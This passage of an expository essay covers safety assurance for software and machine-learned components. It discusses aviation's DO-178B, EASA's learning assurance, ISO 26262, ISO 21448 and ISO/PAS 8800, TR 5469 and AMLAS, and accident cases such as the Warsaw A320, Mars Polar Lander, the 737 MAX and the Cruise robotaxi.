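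Aviation does the reverse. It assumes that software with a fault will fail, and relies entirely on development to prevent faults. On that assumption, P(fault) has to be below about one in a billion to meet the limit for catastrophic failures. Rushby is sceptical that DO-178B achieves this. Up to 2011, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software, but several incidents had involved it, and Rushby estimates from them that the failure rate may be about 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft extensively without claiming credit for it under DO-178B. If that testing alone keeps P(failure, given a fault) below 10⁻³, then DO-178B may achieve a P(fault) of only about 10⁻⁴. Rushby does not claim to know which account is true.

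Multiplying the two probabilities can also give the wrong result, because an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a careful team or a careless one wrote a program. For the careful team both probabilities are 0.001, and for the careless team both are 0.1. Each probability averages about 0.05, and multiplying these averages gives 0.0025. But the actual chance of failure is the average of the two teams' products, 0.000001 and 0.01, which is about 0.005, or twice as much. Rushby's fuller treatment uses the joint distribution of the two beliefs for this reason.

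### How good the evidence is

The good record of aircraft software is the best practical argument for the correctness view, but it is hard to know what produced that record. Rushby lists other possible causes: investigators study accidents conscientiously, new aircraft resemble old ones, and the few companies that write the software have long experience. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, found "little compelling evidence" that standards of this kind work. Conformance and safe operation may go together because careful developers produce both. The paper also reports that several workshop participants thought the best teams would go on building acceptably safe software without a standard.

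Rushby locates the main weakness in the requirements. Essentially all the flight software failures that investigators have traced came from improper requirements, and none came from programming errors. This suggests that developers are good at building what the requirements describe. It also means that the remaining danger is in the requirements themselves, which DO-178B leaves largely to others, as one would expect from Leveson's criticism of correct but unsafe software.

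Rushby would keep aviation's approach but extend the safety analysis a little further down, into the software's top-level requirements. He also recommends monitors, simple programs that check whether a system is violating one of the aircraft's safety requirements. If a monitor raises an alarm, other systems ignore the output of the system it checks. The result is a missing action instead of a wrong one, which helps only if the aircraft can manage without the function.

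### What changes when the component has learned its task

The program that runs a trained model fits the correctness view well, because developers can write requirements for it, trace them to the code and test it as they would a fuel program. The program that runs the model may be perfect, and more checking makes that more likely.

The model itself is different. If tests show that the pedestrian model misses 1 person in 100, and each miss counts as a safety failure, then the developers already know that it has a fault. P(fault) is 1, and the formula reduces to

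P(failure) = 1 × 0.01 = 0.01

More reviews of the same model will not lower this figure. In the possible-perfection argument, confidence that there are no faults supports a claim of a low failure rate, but assessors have no such confidence here. They are left with the measured error rate, as nuclear regulators are with conventional software. Perfection is judged against safety, so the model's developers cannot establish it by showing that the model meets a requirement to detect 99 per cent of people, because that requirement permits dangerous misses.

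A better reply is that a single miss isn't necessarily a safety failure. In the car with the more sensitive controller, the dangerous fault is a tendency to miss the same person repeatedly. Developers who have never seen this in tests don't know that P(fault) is 1, but they have little reason to put it far below 1. A reviewer can find a mistake in conventional code by comparing each line with a requirement, but can't tell from reading the model's millions of numbers that it will miss a woman standing in half shade. Engineers have proved limits on the outputs of some small networks, and such a proof could justify a lower P(fault).

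The testing objectives are also less useful for neural networks. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore reach 100 per cent coverage, which would be evidence of very thorough testing in ordinary code but shows almost nothing about how thoroughly a network has been tested.

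Monitors can partly restore the correctness argument. Rushby explains that, under certain conditions, engineers can multiply a system's failure rate by the probability that its monitor is imperfect. Suppose a network recommends cruising altitudes, and 1 recommendation in 1,000 is above the aircraft's maximum. An ordinary program can compare each recommendation with the maximum and reject any that exceeds it. If the chance that this program has a fault is also 1 in 1,000, an excessive altitude gets through at most about once in a million recommendations. This works because the check is much simpler than the task. A monitor for the pedestrian model would have to detect whether a person is in the lane, which is the problem the developers needed a learned model to solve.

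### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has changed its approach where the old argument fails. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA explains that safety assessments normally treat only hardware as failing at random. Software reliability is "not quantified per se", because engineers rely on recognised development methods to make errors unlikely enough.

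For a system with a learned component, EASA also expects applicants to define measures of the model's performance as part of the safety assessment. They have to consider what happens when the model receives inputs from outside its intended conditions, and identify its failure modes and sources of uncertainty. The resulting risk should be no higher than that of an equivalent conventional system.

Engineers can thus use a model's error rate much as they use a valve's failure rate. The comparison has limits, because a worn valve may fail at any moment, whereas a model that misses a person in half shade will probably miss the next person who stands there.

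EASA extends the development process with what it calls "learning assurance". Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its definition, which requires applicants to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance". The component must also cope with new data and small disturbances to its inputs.

Developers document where the data came from, whether its labels are right and whether it covers the intended conditions. They test the model on independent data and estimate how much worse it could perform on inputs it has never seen. They usually train the model on powerful computers on the ground, so they must also show that moving it to the aircraft's computer has not degraded its behaviour.

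According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept no learned components at assurance level A or B, and at other levels it will accept only models that learned from labelled examples before entering service. They attribute these restrictions to limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. Developers also can't claim a lower assurance level for a model just because it is a small part of a larger system.

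Most of this is still guidance or proposal. In November 2025, EASA published a notice of proposed rules on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) says a second notice was due in 2026 to write the framework into the regulations for each branch of aviation. EASA's paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors lists the first notice but not a second (EASA, 2026).

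EASA also published a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on extending the paper to systems that learn by trial and error and to operations in which the human user may not be present.

### A standard still in draft

The FAA has started from individual products. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe a small Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function, in which the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA and Collins then agreed what evidence would show that the network met existing rules, including descriptions of its training data and the results of accuracy tests. The case shows that a learned component can pass through the current system when little depends on it, but it doesn't show how one could do so at level A.

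Manufacturers would prefer a single standard that both regulators accept. A joint committee of the engineering society SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation, has been working on one since 2019, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by committee members, describes the seventh draft, which covers only models that learned from labelled examples and do not change in service, and only up to level C. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee missed its June 2026 target for publication, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a new target date of 31 December 2026.

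Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is also concerned that the draft's content puts more emphasis on how developers produce a model than on evaluating the model that actually flies. The FAA wants requirements for properties of the finished model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. This seems reasonable if P(fault) is 1, because a good process can then no longer substitute for a measured failure rate.

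The committee's slides describe a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. But they also describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". On this account, a correct model makes no more errors than its threshold allows, so its safety depends on who sets the threshold and how.

Suppose an aircraft uses a model once per flight hour, and any uncaught error would cause a major failure. The limit for major failures is 10⁻⁵ per hour. A model that is wrong once in 100 uses can meet a 99 per cent accuracy threshold, but if nothing caught its errors, it would cause major failures at 1,000 times the limit. To stay within the limit, the crew or other equipment would have to catch at least 999 of every 1,000 errors.

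## The combined view in the newer standards for AI

A 99 per cent accuracy threshold means little for safety until engineers connect it to harm. Several standards published since 2022 are intended to make that connection for learned components. Engineers first analyse the whole system to decide how much risk is tolerable and what each component must do to keep the risk within that limit. Developers then check the component against its requirements, much as aircraft programmers do. However, under the newer standards, engineers are expected to recognise that the requirements may be wrong and to keep correcting them as they learn more from testing and use.

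### When nothing has broken

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by failures and unintended behaviour. Suppose the braking car hits a woman standing half in shade because its model missed her. The camera, the computer and the code all worked. If the specification allows the model to miss 1 person in 100, the miss was also within the design intent.

The methods in ISO 26262 deal mainly with broken hardware and with mistakes in design and code. An engineer could still call the miss a malfunction, since nobody intended the model to miss her. But a second computer, which can guard against broken hardware, would also miss her if it ran the same model.

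ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses this gap under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, explain that the standard adds functional insufficiencies to the faults that ISO 26262 covers. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in what the designers asked for, such as a requirement that leaves out crouching people. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a camera's poor performance when facing a low sun.

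Either kind can exist for years without hurting anyone, because it leads to hazardous behaviour only under a triggering condition, such as a man crouching in the lane or a woman crossing in front of the setting sun. Engineers can therefore reduce the risk by improving the component or by keeping the car away from the trigger. For example, they could add a radar or lower the car's speed when the sun is in the camera's view.

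A component can matter under ISO 21448 even if ISO 26262 gives it no safety rating. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A perception model judges whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly approves a road, drivers may let go when they still need to steer.

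Because the driver remains responsible for the car, the functional safety analysis rated this hazard "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough. The analysis under ISO 21448 gave it the same severity, an injury that is severe but probably survivable, and the same controllability. But ISO 21448 calls for further evaluation of any hazard that could injure someone and that people cannot generally control, however rare the situation. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm then assumed that the remaining risk was too high and added a requirement for several kinds of sensing to confirm that the road is suitable. The case shows that the two procedures can lead to different results for the same hazard, but because the excess risk was assumed, the case is not evidence that such a feature is dangerous in practice.

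### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. For the braking car, the four groups might contain these scenarios:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A woman stands half in shade, and tests have shown that the model often misses her | A woman crosses in full daylight, and the car stops |
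| **Unknown** | A man carries a large mirror across the road, which nobody has tested, and the model would miss him | A child crosses in a dinosaur costume, which nobody has tested, and the car would stop |

Engineers try to shrink both hazardous groups. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios by analysing the design, driving on public roads and running simulations. Once they know that a mirror hides a person from the model, they can change the car so that it handles the scenario safely, or restrict where people may use it. The scenario then belongs to the group that is known and not hazardous.

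Some hazardous scenarios will remain, so the standard also requires a criterion for accepting the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for setting this criterion. One is that the new system should be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. Engineers divide the criterion among classes of scenario and turn each share into a target for testing in simulation, on test tracks or on public roads. A team can count the known scenarios it has dealt with, but it can only estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones.

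### ISO/PAS 8800 and the parts of a car

ISO 21448 applies to functions that rely on sensors to interpret the car's surroundings, but many uses of AI in cars don't involve this. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance, which it covers and ISO 21448 does not. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish before an industry is ready for a full standard.

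ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the two older standards to the AI elements of a car. Skoglund and colleagues describe which parts each standard covers. In the braking car, ISO 26262 still covers the complete braking function, the brake controller and the ordinary code that resizes each camera image. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the "AI system", meaning the model and the components that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. Because the braking function depends on a camera, the engineers also need ISO 21448.

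ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover the analysis of hazards and risks. Engineers do this analysis for the whole vehicle under the other standards, then pass safety requirements down to the AI system. This approach agrees with Leveson's view of hazards, and an annex to ISO/PAS 8800 works through an example of STPA.

Developers then have to turn each requirement into something they can test. ISO/PAS 8800 has them define the range of inputs more precisely, limit how often the model may give inadequate outputs, and choose measures and thresholds. For the pedestrian model, the vehicle-level requirement might be to detect anyone within 30 metres in time for the car to stop. The range of inputs would include people of different heights and postures, in daylight and at dusk. The limit on outputs might be no more than two misses of the same person in any ten images, and the measure would be the share of people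 for whom the model exceeds that limit.

Suppose the vehicle's risk target allows this for 1 person in 2,000. In tests, it happens for 1 in 5,000 in daylight but 1 in 200 at dusk. Training the model on more images from dusk might correct this. If it doesn't, the engineers could go back to the design of the larger system, as Skoglund and colleagues describe, and restrict the operating conditions or add a different kind of sensor. Relaxing the model's requirement to 1 in 200 would make the model correct without making anyone safer. The engineers can justify the looser requirement only if another part of the car reduces the risk enough to meet the vehicle's target.

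ISO/PAS 8800 arranges this work in a life cycle. After deriving the requirements, developers choose a model type and architecture, specify and check the data, train the model, and verify and validate the AI system. If a test fails, they estimate the effect on safety and look for the root cause, which may be in the model, the data or the safety requirements. The cycle continues after release, as developers collect data on the road and, if necessary, retrain the model, validate the system again and obtain a new approval.

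ISO explains that AI has too many applications, and is changing too quickly, for the document to specify in detail what makes the risk acceptably low. The document instead focuses on principles for building an assurance argument, much like a safety case, for the AI elements in each project. Such an argument can fit an unusual component better than a fixed checklist can, but two companies taking this approach could reach different standards of safety.

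### A battery with a simple monitor

Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates how much charge an electric car's battery holds. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery. This can overheat the battery and, in extreme cases, start thermal runaway, in which heat drives reactions that release more heat. The researchers consider gas escaping from the battery into the passenger compartment the most severe hazard.

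Their design adds a conventional monitor that reads the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the model's estimate when these suggest danger. The engineers can then place many of the safety requirements on the monitor, which is simple enough to develop under ISO 26262. The model would be free of all safety requirements only if the monitor could catch every way the model can fail. This monitor catches only some of them, so the developers must still show under ISO/PAS 8800 that the model handles problems such as an estimate that sticks at a plausible value. One method is to feed the model deliberately disturbed sensor readings and observe how its errors change.

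Voltage and temperature indicate overheating fairly directly, so the battery is much easier to monitor than the lane ahead of the braking car.

ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision into an International Standard, so it may soon change. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered projects for the vocabulary and the general requirements of a new ISO 8800 series. According to the scope of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, the general requirements will apply to every kind of AI, and later parts will refine them for particular methods such as machine learning.

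### Classifying AI outside the car

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024) is a technical report for all industries that covers three uses of AI. Engineers may build AI into a safety function, as in the braking car. They may use a conventional safety function, such as a light curtain that stops a learning robot when somebody reaches in, to protect people from equipment that AI controls. Or they may use AI to design a safety function that contains no AI.

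The report proposes an example of a classification scheme, which the Bureau of Indian Standards edition reprints in full. Each application gets a usage level according to the part that AI plays:

| Usage level | Part played by AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works within a safety-related system and can make automated decisions | A pedestrian model that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Works within a safety-related system but cannot make automated decisions | A model that diagnoses wear in a brake sensor |
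| B1 | Helps develop a safety-related function that can make automated decisions | A tool that writes code for the brake controller |
| B2 | Helps develop a safety-related function that cannot make automated decisions | A tool that writes code for a diagnostic routine |
| C | Stands outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A route planner that avoids crowded streets, so that the car needs emergency braking less often |
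| D | Cannot affect the safety function because engineers have isolated it | A music recommender on a separate computer |

The scheme also assigns the AI technology a class. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. A simple formula with parameters set by engineers often falls in this class. Class II technology cannot fully meet those standards, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. For Class III technology, no suitable set of methods is known. The scheme therefore provides no way to use Class III technology at levels A to C, but allows it at level D, where a failure can't affect the safety function.

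One component can contain technology from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network are likely to be in Class I because engineers can review them in the usual way, whereas the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

Usage levels describe a model's role, not the severity of the harm it could cause. A model that could brake a lorry at full force and one that could slow a small warehouse cart would both be at level A1, so engineers still need a risk assessment to decide how much evidence each one requires. People can also disagree about the boundary between Class II and Class III, because a developer who wants to use the pedestrian model has a reason to judge the additional methods sufficient.

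For technology that existing standards do not fully cover, TR 5469 divides the work into acquiring data, inducing knowledge from it, and processing new inputs into outputs. For each stage, developers choose the properties they want, find methods that support them, and set acceptance criteria. For the pedestrian model, they might want the data to cover everyone likely to be on the road, the trained model not to rely on accidental clues such as the stripes of a crossing, and the outputs to include a measure of uncertainty. Developers also have to make an overall argument that connects these criteria with a principle for accepting risk, such as reducing it as low as reasonably practicable.

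The report also warns that a vague specification can undermine the definition of tolerable risk, because what counts as a safety function depends on the specification. If nobody has decided whether the car must brake for animals, engineers cannot say how often it may fail to do so. Specifications of learned tasks are often incomplete.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information rather than requirements. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to go further. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group from the international committees on AI and functional safety is writing the series because the general functional safety standards don't cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. DIN, the German standards body, says Part 1 will contain requirements to use alongside those standards. Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's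 *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026.

### AMLAS, a method for making the argument

Under both ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469, developers are expected to argue that their component is safe enough. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the British engineering institution IET, explains that traditional safety arguments rely on proving that a system behaves predictably and that this behaviour is safe, so AI developers need alternative arguments.

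AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building a safety case. Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. Each of its six stages gives developers a template for part of the argument and a list of the evidence to include.

In the first stage, scoping, developers use the safety requirements for the whole system, along with descriptions of the system and its environment, to decide which requirements the learned component must meet. In the braking car, the component might have to detect anyone within 30 metres in time for the car to stop.

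In the second stage, developers translate this into requirements for machine learning. These cover performance, such as the limit of two misses in ten images, and robustness, such as keeping within that limit in rain, at dusk and when a bag hides part of the person. Developers must also validate these requirements, which should reveal whether the car takes longer to stop than they assumed.

The third stage deals with data. Developers specify what would make the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and then collect three separate sets. They train the model on the first, test it on the second during development, and reserve the third for verification. If the requirements cover people at dusk, a reviewer can check whether all three sets include such people.

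In the fourth stage, developers train the model and record why they chose that type of model and how they traded one property against another, for example by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer pedestrians. In the fifth stage, they verify the finished model on the reserved data, which the people who trained it must not have seen. They may also be able to prove some properties mathematically.

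In the sixth stage, developers put the model into the larger system. They test whether the system still meets its safety requirements with the real camera, computer and brakes, and plan how it will detect and tolerate the model's errors. If the car fails these tests, they return to the earlier stage where the problem arose.

The completed argument links a hazard to a system requirement, and then to the model, its data and its test results. A reviewer who doubts the 99 per cent threshold can ask which hazard it controls and why 99 per cent is enough. AMLAS does not supply a formula for deriving such a number from a limit on harm.

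AMLAS depends on the hazard analysis done before it. If that analysis overlooked people lying in the road, developers could complete all six stages well and still deliver a model that misses them. Hawkins and colleagues later published SACE, a companion method for arguing that the whole autonomous system is safe.

### Hazards that nobody found before release

The main objection to the combined view is that engineers may not be able to find enough of the hazardous scenarios before release. They can derive requirements only from hazards they have thought of or observed, and new situations will always arise on a public street.

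The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) supports much of this objection. It describes many settings for AI as open worlds, in which a system will meet new kinds of objects even within its intended operating conditions. One remedy is a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input differs from those in training. However, a network generally learns only the features it needs for its task. If all the people in the training images were opaque, a model may not have learned any features that would make a man behind a mirror look unusual, so the detector would not raise an alarm.

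Developers can test a novelty detector by withholding some kinds of object from training, such as electric scooters, and checking whether the detector flags them as new. The result predicts future performance only if the withheld objects are typical of the unfamiliar objects that will appear after deployment. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

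Supporters of the combined view can reply that the work continues after release. The National Academies recommend an outer loop, in which engineers detect new situations in use, collect data on them and retrain the system. ISO/PAS 8800 includes a similar process. Use also provides far more experience than testing can. Suppose a hazardous scenario arises once in 10 million hours of driving. A test programme of 100,000 hours has about a 1 per cent chance of encountering it, but 200,000 cars driven for an hour a day would encounter it about every 50 days.

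The loop should not usually run inside the car. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. Its scheme allows learning during use only at level D. For the pedestrian model, the manufacturer would therefore collect recordings, retrain the model, repeat the verification and send out an update.

This reply only partly answers the objection. People on the road bear the risk while the manufacturer learns, so the manufacturer still needs good evidence before release that the risk is tolerable. Monitoring can also miss the most important errors, because a model that fails to detect a person does not record the failure. Engineers need some other sign of it, such as a driver braking hard when the model has reported an empty lane, or radar data that conflict with the camera data.

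A requirement can also become wrong while the model stays the same. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a model that uses a distance sensor to classify whether a worker is far enough from a machine. If the factory later runs the machine faster, the worker needs more room, but the model still classifies the old distance as safe. Its results on the original test data would not change. Somebody has to monitor the machine's speed as well as the model's accuracy to catch the problem.

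## Do systems that meet their requirements cause accidents?

The model in the sped-up factory still meets its requirement even when a worker stands too close to the machine. Many safety engineers believe that most accidents involving software happen in a similar way, with the software meeting requirements that are wrong. The accident record clearly shows that such accidents happen, but their share of the total is much less certain, partly because researchers have counted different things. In addition, industries that check their code thoroughly prevent many of the accidents that programming errors would have caused.

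### What the studies counted

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents in which a control system went wrong. The 12 it described in detail included a fatal crushing, an amputation, an acid spill and a drilling rig that tilted. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), a trade news report, gives HSE's breakdown of the primary causes. The last column of the table below converts the percentages into numbers of incidents.

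| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Inadequate specification is the largest group, but it accounts for less than half of the incidents. Its share might need to be larger, since a change after commissioning can also leave a system with the wrong requirements, as in the factory. But 34 incidents are too few for a precise figure. Even if HSE had chosen them at random, the true share could plausibly be between 30 and 60 per cent. They probably weren't chosen at random, because HSE's *Out of control* (2003) presents its case studies as evidence that people could have prevented obvious defects. The analysis dates from 1995.

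Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied errors that engineers found while testing the software of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Of these, 87 errors in Voyager's software and 122 in Galileo's could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz traced these errors from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process that made the mistake likely.

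The result depends on how far back one traces the causes of the errors. In about half of the errors (52 per cent for Voyager and 47 per cent for Galileo), the software had the required function but performed it wrongly, and so departed from the requirements. But Lutz found that the main human mistake behind such faults was failing to recognise or understand a requirement, and that nearly half of the errors of this kind involved a missing requirement.

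The same error can therefore count as a programming error in one study and a requirements error in another. Suppose a programmer makes a car's brake controller ignore every object closer than two metres, because nobody told them that the camera can report people at that range. A tester will find that the code breaks the requirement to brake for people ahead, and an investigator who asks why will trace the error to an incomplete description of the camera.

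Lutz also compared errors that affected safety with errors that did not, which is unusual in this literature. The safety-related errors came more often from inadequate requirements, and the others more often from the design phase. This is some of the better evidence that requirements matter especially for safety, although it covers only two spacecraft, and the engineers found the errors before they could do any harm.

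*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, by Prokop, covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in spacecraft and aircraft. Teams at NASA judged that additional code could have prevented 40 per cent of the incidents. They classed only 10 of the 55, or 18 per cent, as traditional programming errors. The others included wrong data, mistaken commands from operators, and faulty logic that was not a simple slip.

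Prokop accepts that missing code could be called a missing requirement, but doubts that developers could have written requirements detailed enough to prevent many of these errors. In 2007, for example, F-22 fighters lost navigation and communication when their computers crashed at the International Date Line. Prokop asks whether someone should have written a requirement about crossing the line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem.

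After almost any accident, an investigator can write a requirement that would have prevented it and record that requirement as missing. Investigators who don't also ask what engineers could reasonably have known beforehand will tend to blame requirements too often.

### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. Ground spoilers (panels that destroy a wing's lift after landing) and reverse thrust are dangerous in flight, so engineers had restricted when they could be used. The spoilers would extend only if the landing gear on both sides carried at least 6,300 kilograms, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust would work only if the landing gear on both sides carried that weight. The crew could not override these conditions, according to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report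 on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

The crew had heard warnings of sudden changes in the wind, so they approached about 20 knots faster than usual, and a strong tailwind increased their speed over the ground. They also banked to counter a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the left landing gear did not compress until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reverse thrust began to work only then, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

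The software did what its designers intended, but the conditions they specified did not cover an aircraft that was on the ground with most of its weight still on its wings. The delay probably mattered. If the aircraft had slowed from its first touchdown at the average rate it later achieved, about 2.1 metres per second squared, it would have stopped in roughly 1,800 metres, and it had 2,030 left. This estimate is optimistic, because wheels that carry little weight don't brake well.

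The commission nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause. The tailwind was well above the permitted 10 knots, and the pilots could have abandoned the landing after touching down. The commission mentioned the aircraft's design only as an influence on the crew's actions, although it recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. A researcher who recorded one primary cause for each accident would probably classify Warsaw as pilot error, and the faulty requirement would not appear in the statistics.

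### Mars Polar Lander, 1999

NASA's Mars Polar Lander had to cut its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching down, or it might tip over. Sensors in its three legs were meant to signal contact with the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent, and they required the software to guard against premature signals. But Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* explains that the software requirements did not specifically describe these false signals, so the designers did not account for them.

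The software probably treated one of these signals as a landing and shut down the engines when it began to use the sensor data, 40 metres above the surface. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. Nobody can confirm this, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The JPL Special Review Board, set up by the laboratory that managed the mission, still had little doubt about the cause in its report, *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*.

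The Board also found that a team of more than 50 specialists had identified this possible failure before the landing. They dropped their concern after the contractor, Lockheed Martin, described the software's design and testing. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) adds that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for checking that the software would ignore brief false signals. After a test of the legs, engineers also corrected some wiring but did not repeat the full test.

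The software followed its detailed requirements but violated the general requirement to guard against premature signals. The detailed requirements omitted the signals that mattered, so the loss involved both a violated requirement and incomplete ones.

In most of the five spacecraft losses that Leveson studied, the components met their specifications but caused damage in combination. But two of the five involved simpler mistakes. An engineer entered a wrong constant in a Titan rocket's flight software, which left a military satellite in a useless orbit. A ground program for Mars Climate Orbiter used English units instead of metric ones, which led to the loss of the spacecraft.

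### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter any unwanted activation. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots could not recover, and the crashes killed 346 people.

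Prokop classes the crashes as an unanticipated response to faulty sensor input, involving missing code but no programming error in the traditional sense. The fault was therefore a gap in the specification. Prokop also counts the crashes among the "unknown-unknowns", problems that developers could not have discovered beforehand with reasonable effort, which is questionable because sensors are known to fail. Aviation has a rule against designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, but it did not stop this design because Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic. That mistake in the analysis of harm led to the wrong requirements.

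### What aviation's record leaves out

Systems that meet their requirements can cause accidents, and aviation's software record is clean only if "software failure" means a departure from requirements. Rushby reported in 2011 that nobody had ascribed a passenger crash to software error, which seemed to favour aviation's emphasis on correctness. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) reported much the same, with more than 22,000 certified jets in service. But Daniels also cites the Warsaw crash, which destroyed an airliner with passengers on board, as an example of software that faithfully implemented unsafe requirements. The same definition of failure excludes the 737 MAX crashes, in which commands from software brought down two airliners.

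Other accidents since 2011 fall outside the record because they did not happen in passenger service. In 2012, a Tu-204 carrying only its crew crashed on landing, killing five of the eight people aboard. Prokop attributes this to unanticipated landing circumstances combined with features of the design, which sounds similar to the Warsaw accident. In 2015, an Airbus A400M military transport crashed on a test flight, killing four people, because software parameters were missing after installation. The engineers clearly did not intend this, and the crash could have been prevented without changing the requirements for flight.

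The crash record also depends on pilots. Daniels describes a Boeing 777 that pitched unexpectedly after the unit supplying its air data failed. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally. An incident like this isn't counted as a crash, whether the fault was in the code or in the requirements.

### How checking changes the causes that remain

Even an accurate count of accident causes can be misleading about how much correctness matters. Suppose an industry's programs start with 100 dangerous errors in their requirements and 100 in their code. Reviews and tests remove 50 of the requirements errors and 99 of the code errors. If each remaining error is equally likely to cause an accident, requirements errors will account for 50 of every 51 accidents, or 98 per cent.

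The 98 per cent describes the errors that got through, and it is high because the checks on the code worked so well. Without those checks, all 100 coding errors would remain and the industry would have about three times as many accidents, so the figure does not show that checking the code is a waste of money.

The available figures fit this explanation. Aircraft developers check their code very thoroughly, and almost all the software failures in Rushby's account came from requirements. In the more ordinary workplaces covered by HSE, specification accounted for 44 per cent and design and implementation for 15 per cent. Prokop classes failures in two medical devices as programming errors: the Therac-25 radiation machine, which killed four people in the 1980s, and an infusion pump linked to one death and 55 injuries in 2020. *Mars Code* (2014), an article in Communications of the ACM, lists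 basic coding and design errors among the main concerns for space missions.

These comparisons are rough because each source classifies causes differently. There is also little direct evidence that more checking leaves fewer errors. Daniels cites an analysis of aircraft code that found no significant difference between assurance levels A and B. But the two levels have nearly the same objectives, so this is weak evidence of what would happen if developers stopped checking.

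Accident statistics also leave out accidents that working software has prevented. Rushby credits improved ground-proximity warnings with largely eliminating crashes in which disoriented pilots fly a sound aircraft into the ground. Such crashes used to cause half of all aviation deaths. These warnings save people only if their software detects the ground in time.

### Accidents involving learned components

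On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. As Koopman and Widen describe the accident, the taxi braked hard but struck her. After stopping, it lost track of her and pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath.

This was probably both a departure from the specification and a gap in it. Any sensible specification would require the car's perception system to keep track of a person the car has just hit. But the car was designed to pull over after a crash, which is often a good idea because it clears the road. The design apparently did not require the car to establish first where the injured person was. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change how they responded after a collision, which supports this reading.

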